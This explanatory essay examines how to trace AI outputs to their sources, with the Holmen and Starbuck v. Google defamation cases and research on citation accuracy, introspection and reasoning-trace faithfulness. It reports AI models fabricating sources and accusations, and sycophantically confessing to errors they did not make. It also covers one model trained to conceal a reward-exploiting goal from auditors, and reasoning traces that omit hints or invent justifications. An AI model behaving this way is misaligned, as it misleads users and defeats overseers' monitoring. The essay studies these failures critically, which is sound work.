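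The tool first finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, and keeps the longest version of each. A stretch cannot run past the end of a sentence. Scanning trillions of tokens for each stretch would take too long, so Liu and colleagues build an index in advance. It lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary, and one lookup from each starting point in the answer gives the longest match.

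Most matches are trivial, such as "in the media due to". To filter these out, the tool scores each stretch by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data:

score = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

The longer a stretch of text and the rarer its words, the lower its score. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring stretches, up to a number equal to 5 per cent of the answer's token count, which would be about ten for an answer as short as Holmen's. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and answer. The process takes about four and a half seconds on average.

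If an OLMo model had written the Holmen story, the tool would probably highlight phrases such as "sentenced to 21 years in prison" and show reports of other men's trials. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. A hurried reader could still easily mistake a report about another father for proof of the accusation.

The index would be more useful for a direct search on Holmen's name. It can count how often any phrase occurs in the data and retrieve the documents that contain it. If the name occurs four times, someone can read all four documents and check whether any mentions a murder. If it never occurs, that is good evidence that the model did not learn the accusation from a page about him. The search would need to cover other spellings, and it would miss an article that referred to him only as "a man from Trondheim".

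A source is much harder to find when the model has changed its wording. *OLMoTrace* matches only exact text, and *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of how this affects searches for computer code. The researchers changed the names of variables and functions in code snippets, then tried to find the originals. OLMoTrace did better than their own method on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each changed name breaks a long match into short fragments that many documents share.

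A story about a real person could present the same problem. If the model had copied another man's case and replaced his name and town with Holmen's, the output would not match the source at those words. The search might then return dozens of crime reports, with the original among them.

### Estimating which documents made a difference

Influence functions estimate how the probability of an output would change if the developer had given one training document slightly more or less weight. Retraining the model once for each document would answer this directly, but at an absurd cost. The influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

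influence ≈ g_output · H⁻¹ · g_document

Here g_document is the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights, and g_output is the direction that would make the output more likely. If the two point the same way, the document made the output more likely. The term H⁻¹ corrects for the rest of the training data, which constrains some weights more than others.

This could find a source that text matching misses, such as a Norwegian article behind an English answer. But the calculation requires g_document for every candidate document, and H describes how each weight interacts with every other. Liu and colleagues trace the approach to a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang, and say it is effective on a small scale but intractable for trillions of tokens. They match text instead, which takes less computation, and assume that documents with the same wording as the output are likely to have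 influenced it.

Holmen might not learn much even from a perfect calculation. If the false story about him came from a general pattern in crime reporting, the pattern's influence would be spread over thousands of articles, and removing any one of them would change almost nothing. A truthful report about a different family can also make a false sentence about Holmen more probable, so a high score would not mean that a document contained the accusation.

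For either method, an affected person depends on the developer, unless the model happens to be one of the few with published training data.

### Whether cited pages support the claim

ChatGPT has gained web search since it answered Holmen, and noyb concedes in its complaint that this may make a repeat of the false claims less likely. Several groups have measured how often the pages linked in AI answers contain what the answers claim, and their results differ widely.

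The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports one of the largest tests. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries worked with the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, to put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one, according to the German broadcaster DW. They found significant sourcing problems in 31 per cent of the answers. Gemini had the highest rate, at 72 per cent, followed by ChatGPT at 24 and Copilot and Perplexity at 15 each.

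These figures include answers with no sources as well as answers whose sources did not support them, and 42 per cent of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. The broadcasters had also prompted the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which may have encouraged false attributions. Still, many answers cited sources that did not support them. One Perplexity answer claimed that the German news programme *Tagesschau* describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the cited report did not contain this. The Finnish broadcaster Yle wrote of "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of research but do not support the text.

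Broadcasters are affected parties too, since the assistants credited them with statements they had not made. Some links pointed to pages on the broadcasters' sites that had never existed, and Norway's NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted its reporting.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions that required many searches. Their software extracted each cited sentence, opened the link, and had another language model judge whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent led to relevant pages. The share of pages that supported the facts ranged from 39 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since been released.

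Support also fell as the researchers let two of the models make more tool calls, such as searches:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

An employer who orders a long background report on an applicant may therefore get less reliable citations than one who asks a quick question.

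The method probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it wasn't meant to cover. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. People had reviewed only 50 to 100 of its decisions.

Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's research agent to 94 per cent for Claude with search. It also cites a benchmark built from real Perplexity requests, on which the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. In financial reports, *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10 to 20 per cent of claims could not be verified from their citations. One report stated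 that Britain's competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the cited government page gave the date as 3 November.

The tests used different questions, systems and standards, so an affected person has no single error rate to quote to a court. But they show that a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence for the sentence beside it. Few readers will find this out for themselves, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

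### Whether the cited page produced the claim

The Munich court found that the linked pages did not contain the claims, so the citations did not support them. But a citation can support a claim and still be unfaithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes one way this happens, called post-rationalization, in which a model answers from what it learned in training and then cites a page that happens to agree. The paper defines a citation as faithful only if the system retrieved the page and the page both supports the statement and causally affected it.

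The researchers tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere had trained to give answers with citations. It first selects relevant documents, then writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them. They gave it questions that people had typed into a search engine, along with five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added just that phrase to the end of a different document, where it gave no support for the answer. They asked the question again to see whether the model would cite the altered document.

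The comparison covers the 63 to 70 per cent of cases in which the same phrase appeared in the new answer. When the researchers had altered a random document, the model cited it in 12 per cent of these cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57 per cent for documents the model had previously judged relevant but not cited, and 55 per cent for documents it had cited for something else. The model seems to have often chosen citations by looking for matching words in a document on the right topic.

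Wallat and colleagues summarise this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57 per cent of citations, which overstates the result. The figure is how often the trap worked under the conditions where it worked best, so it does not show how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The test also assumes that the added phrase did not change how the model reached its answer, and they acknowledge that they did not verify this. They studied only one model and describe their evidence as limited.

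Their other argument does not depend on the experiment. If a system writes its answer first and then looks for supporting pages, its links cannot show what produced the text, however well the pages support it. An affected person usually cannot tell whether a system works this way, and only the company can remove a page from the retrieved documents and repeat the question.

### What Holmen could do with each kind of attribution

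Holmen would probably benefit most from a search of the training data for his name. If it found an article that accused him, he would have a publisher to contact. If it found only harmless pages, he could answer people who assume the story must have some basis. He would still need other evidence that the story was false, which he already has.

OpenAI could run such a search, because the method works for any model whose provider holds the training data. The Irish regulator could probably require one, since the GDPR lets authorities demand the information they need for an investigation. noyb did not request one in its complaint. If the search found nothing, only OpenAI could fix the problem, which would strengthen the case for an order to retrain or block.

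Influence scores would give Holmen a long list of reports about other families, and he could not check the calculation. The list would most likely not identify a page to correct or prove that no such page exists. The scores might be more useful to OpenAI's engineers if they wanted to know which kinds of text lead the model to invent crimes.

If a future answer repeats the accusation with a link, Holmen can check the page without anyone's permission. If the page contains the accusation, he can ask the publisher to correct it. He would then need to ask ChatGPT the question again many times, because the model might have made the claim without that page. If the page does not contain the accusation, he can show OpenAI that its citation is wrong, as the Munich publishers did with Google. He still would not know whether the accusation came from another page, from the training data, or from no document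 at all.

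## A chatbot's account of itself as evidence: Starbuck v. Google

Google's AI products gave Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist, far more explanation than ChatGPT gave Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When users asked about false accusations against Starbuck, the chatbots cited sources, said they had invented the accusations, said how many people had received them and gave a motive. Starbuck sued Google for defamation in Delaware in October 2025 and offered some of these explanations as evidence. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit, partly because she could not rule out that the chatbot had described itself correctly.

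### Twenty-two accusations with invented sources

In his *Complaint*, Starbuck (2025) sues over 22 outputs dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Nine concern sexual misconduct, including the rape of a minor. Four place him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021, when he was in Tennessee. Others describe stalking, abuse of a nanny and of an ex-wife who does not exist, a false claim of military service, a criminal record, and a shooting over a parking space. Google has not argued that any of them is true.

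Starbuck attributes most of these outputs to Gemma, a family of smaller Google models, and the later ones to Gemini, Google's main chatbot. Claims Journal reported that the ruling concerned Bard, Gemini's predecessor. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, a Google spokesperson also described most of the allegations as Bard errors that the company had addressed in 2023. Starbuck describes Bard's errors but is not suing over them.

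Many of the outputs came with sources. Gemma cited articles in the Daily Beast, Mediaite, NBC News and Rolling Stone that, according to Starbuck, never existed. The links were dead or led to a general news page. Gemma cited one supposed Rolling Stone article for accusations of domestic violence, illegal campaign finance and misconduct in the adult film industry. It also cited a real document, the congressional report on the Capitol riot, which does not mention Starbuck. Another output credited a named Wall Street Journal reporter with a nonexistent article about Starbuck, which is also a false claim about the reporter.

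The Munich publishers had to explain that a real article was about somebody else. An invented article is easier to refute, because the newspaper can confirm that it never published it. But a reader who finds a dead link may assume that the newspaper took the article down.

### What Google had heard from Starbuck

Starbuck first complained on 13 December 2023, the day he learned that Bard had linked him to a white supremacist, in a post on X that tagged Google, its chief executive and its chief scientist. A Google employee who had tested Bard contacted him the same day and asked for details by email. He posted again on 22 February 2024, tagging a senior director for Bard, who then began following his account. Two days later, the employee who had contacted him wrote that she had tried to help but failed, and had resigned.

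Starbuck's lawyers sent letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and Google's legal support team confirmed receipt. These letters matter more than the posts because they concern the current products and predate all 22 outputs. But neither side gave the court copies, so Judge Adams did not know which false statements the letters identified, if any. The letters could have warned Google about the later accusations only if its products were already making similar ones.

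### Two statements about Google

Starbuck's complaint presents Gemini's explanations of its own behavior alongside an exchange of 9 September 2025. Gemini's output in reply to a user's prompt described a "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about him. It also included the claim that Gemini had delivered false and defamatory information about him to "approximately 2,843,917 unique users". It attributed the problem to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people with whom Google's executives disagree politically. A later output gave the motive as silencing a critic of Google's "censorship policies". Starbuck does not reproduce the prompts behind these replies.

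Starbuck's own complaint gives reasons to doubt these statements. In 2023 Bard told him that Google had acknowledged its error and apologised to him, but Starbuck says Google did neither. In August 2025 Gemma withdrew an accusation of sexual abuse, then said that the women concerned, who did not exist, had really complained of workplace mistreatment. The user count is also odd, because it appears among the statements from September, yet Starbuck gives the same figure as the total on 22 October, the day he filed suit. A real running count would presumably have risen in between, since he alleges that the false answers continued.

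Google asked the court to disregard both statements. It pointed out that most of the complaint describes a system that routinely gets facts about Starbuck wrong, yet he wants the court to believe what the same system says about its users and design. Brittain (2025) reports in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* that Google also accused Starbuck of deliberately misusing its tools to make them "hallucinate". Starbuck's lawyer called this "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming".

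### Why the judge did not discount them

Google had filed a motion to dismiss, which comes before either side has to hand over documents. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a valid claim. In Delaware, a claim can proceed if success is "reasonably conceivable", which the Delaware Superior Court describes as closer to possibility than to probability. Federal courts apply a somewhat higher standard, requiring the claim to be plausible. The description of Volokh and Bambauer's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a video discussion recorded six days after the ruling, calls Delaware's pleading rules "unusually permissive".

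Google's argument about the user count concerned publication, which in defamation law means that the statement reached at least one person other than the plaintiff. This requirement is an obstacle for people who discover false claims about themselves by questioning a chatbot, because their own conversations with it are not evidence that anyone else saw the claims. Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had received false statements. He also said that two people had approached him, a woman whose mothers' group had found assault allegations in a Google AI "biography" of him and someone who believed he had taken part in the Capitol riot.

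Judge Adams used the user count to link the 22 outputs to a wider audience. She reasoned that if 2.8 million people had received something false about Starbuck, she could infer for now that some of them had received the statements he was suing over. The count could be right only if Google's AI tracked the users it answered and counted its false answers correctly, and if Starbuck had not manipulated it into giving the figure. With so little in the record, she thought all of this was possible, though she acknowledged that he might find it hard to prove later. The two people who had approached him were enough to show that what they had read was published, so a narrower version of the suit would probably have survived without the count.

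Google also relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, but the judge in that Georgia case ruled after the parties had gathered evidence about the one person who read the answer. Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

The claim of engineered bias concerned actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Both sides agreed, for this motion, to treat Starbuck as a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice, as James Keene does. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind, and at trial the proof must be clear and convincing. The plaintiff can use circumstantial evidence, such as a motive, an invented story, or a refusal to correct a known error.

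This rule fits newspapers better than chatbots. An editor usually reads an article before it appears, but presumably nobody at Google read the story about the parking space before a user did. Starbuck therefore needs to show that someone knew in advance what the system was likely to write about him. Proof of an engineered bias would show this, because the engineers would have known they were building a system to produce falsehoods.

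Judge Adams would not rule out that Google's AI:

1. can review and understand its own programming and design
2. therefore knows that Google engineered it to defame people such as Starbuck
3. reported this accurately to the person who asked

She called the theory sensational but declined to disregard it before discovery, when the parties exchange documents and question witnesses. She wrote that Google was in effect asking her to infer that the AI never told the truth. That seems a little unfair to Google, which needed only to argue that nothing made this statement more credible than the invented Rolling Stone article. But judges are not supposed to weigh credibility on a motion to dismiss. She had other grounds for letting the malice claim proceed, including the letters, the posts and the fabricated sources, so the chatbot's statement that it was biased may not have changed the outcome.

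The ruling leaves most of the larger questions open. Google assumed for the motion that an AI output can be defamatory, and the judge put off deciding Google's argument about disclaimers because she had no evidence of what users saw.

### Whether a chatbot can make an admission

When Starbuck filed suit, Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written about libel by AI systems, called the confessions "red herrings" in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*. He does not think a chatbot's statements about facts or law are admissions by the company that owns it, or even evidence of what the facts and law are. In his view, the knowledge that counts is that of Google the company. He thought Starbuck's other allegations could support liability, especially the claim that Google's executives and lawyers knew about the false statements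 and let them continue.

Volokh's view seems right when the confessions are offered as proof that what they say is true. If a Google engineer told a friend that her team had built in a bias against conservatives, a court would take an interest because she, unlike the chatbot, was in a position to know. The chatbot's text could still be used to show what the product wrote. And if someone at Google had read the confession in September, it would have alerted them to a problem even if every detail was wrong.

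Calvert (2026) also calls this way of proving actual malice "sensational" in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, a commentary the American Enterprise Institute published in September. In the subtitle, Calvert asks what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker". Informers are useful because they have inside knowledge, and researchers have tested how much of it language models have.

### Can a model inspect its own design?

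A chatbot can repeat what was in its training data, which in Gemini's case very likely included arguments about Google's politics. It can also use the text it is given, such as the user's accusations and any hidden instructions from the company. The judge's theory requires that the chatbot also have access to its own workings.

An experiment on simple arithmetic suggests that such access is poor. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable approximation of the model, traced which internal features activated which others, and checked their account by altering some of those features in the original model. They found two parallel paths that together produced 95. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out the last digit using a learned association between numbers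 ending in 6 and 9 and a sum ending in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The model's description of its method probably came from the many explanations of addition in its training data. If a model can't accurately describe how it just added two numbers, its account of how a company designed it deserves little trust.

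However, models seem to have some access to their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It almost never reported one when Lindsey had added nothing. This is evidence of a real but unreliable ability to detect what is active in the model at that moment, which is very different from detecting Google's reasons for designing Gemini in a certain way.

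Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), however, found no evidence that models have special access to themselves. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, they asked 21 open models questions about sentences, such as which of two was grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. If a model had special access to itself, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than a similar model's, but they did not.

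### Could it know about a bias?

*Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) is the research most favourable to Starbuck's theory. The researchers trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in which the example answers always took the riskier option, but never described that behaviour. When they then asked the model about itself, it used words such as "bold" and rated its appetite for risk as high. A model they trained to write insecure code also reported that its code was insecure.

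*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025) extends this to finer detail. The researchers trained models to choose between things such as flats using randomly generated preferences, for example how much natural light should count compared with size. The models could then state roughly how much weight they gave each feature, and further training made their reports more accurate.

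If Google had trained Gemini to invent accusations against conservatives, Gemini might well be able to report this tendency. Its statement about a "tendency to fabricate" is a report of this kind, but if the user had just pointed out several fabrications, that would be a simpler explanation.

The claim that the bias was deliberate goes much further. GPT-4o could describe its preference for risk, but nothing in those results suggests that it could tell whether the researchers had produced that preference on purpose or by choosing their examples carelessly. The intentions of Google's executives are facts about people. A model could learn them from a document in its training data or instructions, but is unlikely to learn them by examining its own behaviour.

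### Would it report accurately?

Chatbots also tend to agree with whoever is questioning them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had several models answer factual questions and then told them that the answer seemed wrong. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions. Companies have since worked on the problem, and newer models may be much harder to sway. Still, a chatbot's confession is weak evidence unless the court can see the questions that came before it.

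Lindsey's introspection paper shows that a model can also be wrong about its own intentions. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write the word. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the model's internal activity pattern for "bread" at an earlier point in the conversation, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Ordinary users cannot manipulate a model this way, but the result weakens any argument that a chatbot must have acted on purpose because it says it did.

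A denial from the chatbot would have been no better as evidence. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and not to reveal this goal. Four teams then looked for the goal without knowing what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team could only send the model questions, as Starbuck could, and did not find it.

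Companies can train models to report more honestly. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 to write a separate report after each answer on whether it had followed its instructions. The reports often disclosed when an answer was dishonest or cut corners, and training modestly improved this. But such a report covers work the model has just done and still has in its context. It would not give the model information about why its developer had trained it in a particular way.

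None of these experiments tested Gemini, and stronger models may introspect better. Google could run similar tests on the version Starbuck quoted, if it has kept a copy.

### What Google's records could show

To count the people who had received false statements about Starbuck, Gemini would have needed a tool for searching Google's logs and a way to separate true answers from false ones. Starbuck does not allege that Gemini had either. Introspection would not have supplied the count, because ordinary use does not change a model's weights and a chatbot answering one person does not normally see other people's conversations.

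Anyone could easily check the figure by asking the same question in several new chats. A number from a real record should stay the same or rise slowly. They could also ask about an invented person. If Gemini produced a figure of two million misled users for that person too, nobody should rely on the figure for Starbuck.

Google's server logs would be much better evidence of publication. Such logs typically record each question and answer with the time, the account and the model version. Google could use them to count how many accounts received each of the 22 statements and to separate Starbuck and his associates from strangers. The logs would also show whether someone had asked the chatbot to make something up, which would test Google's claim of misuse. They might be incomplete, since companies delete old conversations. Google also publishes Gemma's weights, so anyone can run the model on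 their own computer, and Google would have no record of those answers.

Logs could also help to test for political bias, but a fair test would require asking the same questions many times about several hundred public figures from different parties. Starbuck offers one comparison, alleging that Bard wrote arguments for executing him but refused to write any for executing Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman. This comparison is better evidence of bias than the confession because it concerns how the system behaved, but one answer about each person proves little when answers vary at random.

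Even a large and consistent difference would not show that anyone at Google intended it. To show intent, Starbuck would need training instructions, internal test results or emails between the people who built the system. He can now ask for these in discovery.

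## Do reasoning traces report what decided the answer? The hint experiments

Google's chatbots explained their accusations against Robby Starbuck only after users had asked about them. A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can shape it, so it should be better evidence of how an accusation arose. But the user's question, any retrieved pages and what the model learned in training can each affect the answer without appearing in the trace. Researchers have measured how often this happens by planting an influence and checking whether it appears in the trace.

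### Planting a hint

We can't check whether a trace reports what produced an ordinary answer, because nobody knows for certain what did. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues addressed this problem in 2023. They gave models prompts containing features that favoured a particular answer, such as the opinion of a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers but did not appear in their step-by-step explanations.

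Young uses a later version of the method, which has four steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that favours a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes it is correct.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted option. If it doesn't, nothing shows that the hint had any effect.
4. Have another language model read the trace from the second run and judge whether it acknowledges the hint.

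The result is a fraction:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

The third step is imperfect because models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason. A few of the switches would have happened without the hint, and in those cases the trace left nothing out. The rate also covers only the planted hint, so a trace that mentions the hint may still omit something else.

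Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, changed the trace instead of the question. They cut traces short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the model's answer changed. A model that gives the same answer with most of its reasoning removed probably did not need that reasoning. They found that the answer depended heavily on the trace in some tasks and very little in others.

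### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1

The best-known rates come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models. They used six kinds of hint: someone's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a visual pattern, data attached to the question, code from a grading program, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

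According to Anthropic's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. For the more troubling hints, such as the message about unauthorised access, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking trace is no sign that the model has disclosed everything.

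The researchers also trained a model in settings where following a wrong hint earned a reward. It learned to follow the hints more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the settings it mentioned them in less than 2 per cent of its traces, and it often made up a justification. In Anthropic's example, a quiz question about what increases cancer risk comes with a hint that favours "fish". The model argues at length that fish is the right answer and never mentions the hint. If something similar happened when a model made an accusation against a job applicant, the employer would read what looked like grounds for the accusation.

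Anthropic acknowledges that quizzes with planted hints are artificial, and that the models could have answered these questions without writing out any reasoning.

### How the rates have changed

Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The rates ranged from 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the overall rate was 70 per cent across 10,276 switched answers. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

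These figures are far higher than those from 2025, but much of the difference probably comes from changes in the test. DeepSeek R1 scored 39 per cent in Chen's experiment and 75 per cent in this one. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted a wider range of acknowledgements, and that DeepSeek may have updated the model.

How often traces are found to acknowledge a hint depends a good deal on the method used to judge them. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, argues that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model that a single number can capture. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one judge (Claude Sonnet 4) found an acknowledgement in 54 per cent of the traces, while a procedure that began with a keyword search found one in 97 per cent of the same traces. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor,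 but Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. Many traces presumably mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer on other grounds. A court would have the same difficulty deciding whether an answer about an applicant depended on a report about a namesake that the trace mentioned in passing.

The rate also varied with the type of hint. Traces acknowledged the message about unauthorised access in 79 per cent of cases, but a claim about the model's own earlier answer in only 36 per cent. Social pressure seems less likely to show up in the trace than an obvious breach of the rules. If an employer asks a leading question, such as whether an applicant is the woman who was convicted of fraud, the question could help produce the accusation, and the trace might well not mention that influence.

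Young also ran a keyword search for references to the hint, which found them in about 88 per cent of traces but only 29 per cent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Anyone who sees only the answer therefore misses most of these references.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta 2026) tested 11 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models mentioned the hint in 21 per cent of trials. This figure is not comparable with the earlier rates because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. When Mehta instructed the models to report any hints they noticed, they did so every time. But in a separate test with no hints, models given the same kind of instruction reported a hint in 68 per cent of trials. A company that told its model to list every influence on an answer would probably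 get a mix of real and invented ones.

### Influences that arrive through a search

The experiments so far put the hint in the question, but a false claim about a person is more likely to reach the model through a search result or a file. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters where the information appears. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models information about a person's preferences, such as liberal or conservative views, and then a task those views might affect, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The same words appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool that the model had supposedly called.

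They then took the answers that followed the preference and counted how often the trace recorded a decision to follow it. For all 15 models, traces recorded this decision less often when the information came from the tool, with a gap of 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

This result may be less worrying than it looks for people whom a search answer misdescribes, because a preference is an unusual kind of influence. A model asked for a balanced view arguably shouldn't act on a preference at all, whereas a page that accuses an applicant of fraud is ordinary evidence that the model has good reason to cite.

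*VisualTrust* (2026) is closer to that case. The researchers asked models questions about videos, some versions of which showed a misleading claim on the screen. They examined 100 traces from Gemini 3.5 Flash in which the claim had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and 99 cited the claim as grounds for the answer. In another 100 traces, the model saw the claim and still answered correctly. Of these, 76 cited the claim and rejected it, and five relied on it. The result covers only one model, and another language model labelled the traces, but it suggests that traces record open use of a false source much more reliably than a subtle nudge.

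The newest models may be harder to check. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The same post says OpenAI has found the traces of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside researchers have difficulty testing this because the leading labs generally show only summaries of their models' traces.

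### Loans, jobs and university places

Unlike the tests above, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) examined decisions about people. Seven models decided whether to approve loan applications, interview candidates and admit students. The study compared each model's decisions on two versions of the same application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's apparent gender. A factor counted as an "unverbalized bias" if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

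In one example, adding a sentence about religious affiliation to a loan application changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, though the applicant's finances stayed the same. In the rejection, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern. In the approval, it decided that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither the rejection nor the approval cited religion.

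Across 2,500 applications, the model approved people with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. Some of those flips were probably chance, since almost any change of wording can change the decision in a close case, and in those cases religion had no influence for the model to report. The figure is also low partly because the researchers were looking for factors that models rarely cite, and discarded many others because the models did mention them.

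Still, an applicant who received the rejection and its trace would see a plausible financial reason and might spend weeks gathering evidence about debts. Discovering the effect of religion would require changing that sentence and running the application again, which is roughly what Stewart's proposed right to test would allow. Even then, one flipped decision would be weak evidence, because the researchers needed thousands of applications to establish a difference of this size.

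### What a missing mention proves

Suppose an applicant complains that a lender's model penalised her for her religion. The lender produces the trace, which doesn't mention religion, and argues that religion therefore played no part.

Assume that before anyone reads the trace, it is equally likely that the model used her religion and that it did not. Assume also that a trace mentions a factor the model used 25 per cent of the time, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and never mentions a factor the model did not use. Out of 200 such cases, the model used religion in 100. The trace mentions it in 25 of those and omits it in 75. In the other 100 cases, the trace never mentions it. That makes 175 traces without a mention, and in 75 of them the model used religion anyway:

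P(used | no mention) = (0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 0.43

The trace has lowered the probability from 50 per cent to about 43 per cent, which is not much of a defence. The result depends heavily on how often traces mention the factors that models use:

| Mention rate for factors the model used | Where the rate comes from | Chance the model used a factor its trace omits |
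|---|---|---|
| 25% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, planted hints | 43% |
| 39% | DeepSeek R1, planted hints | 38% |
| 70% | Young's 12 models together | 23% |
| 90% | Young's highest-scoring model | 9% |
| 99% | Gemini 3.5 Flash, on-screen claims | 1% |

Nobody knows which row applies to a given lender's system. The mention rates come from quizzes and videos, and the loan experiment suggests that the rate for religion could be lower than any of them. The result also depends on the starting estimate. If other evidence had put the chance that the model used her religion at 10 per cent, a trace that didn't mention it would lower that chance to about 8 per cent, assuming the 25 per cent mention rate.

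A mention is much stronger evidence, because there are relatively few reasons for a model to cite a factor it ignored and many ways for a used factor to go unmentioned. It isn't proof, since traces do sometimes cite unused factors. Suppose this happens in 5 per cent of the cases where the model did not use religion. The 200 cases then contain 30 mentions, 25 of them from cases where the model used religion, so a mention raises the probability that it did from 50 to 83 per cent. A missing mention still lowers that probability only to 44 per cent.

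The lender could not strengthen its case much by running the application ten times and producing all ten traces. If the model tends to leave religion out of its traces, it will probably do so every time, so the traces are not independent evidence.

This asymmetry favours the affected person, who usually wants to prove that something influenced the answer. A trace that mentions her religion or a namesake's court record helps her, while the company gains little from one that doesn't. But she has to obtain the trace first, and a summary might leave out the line she needs.

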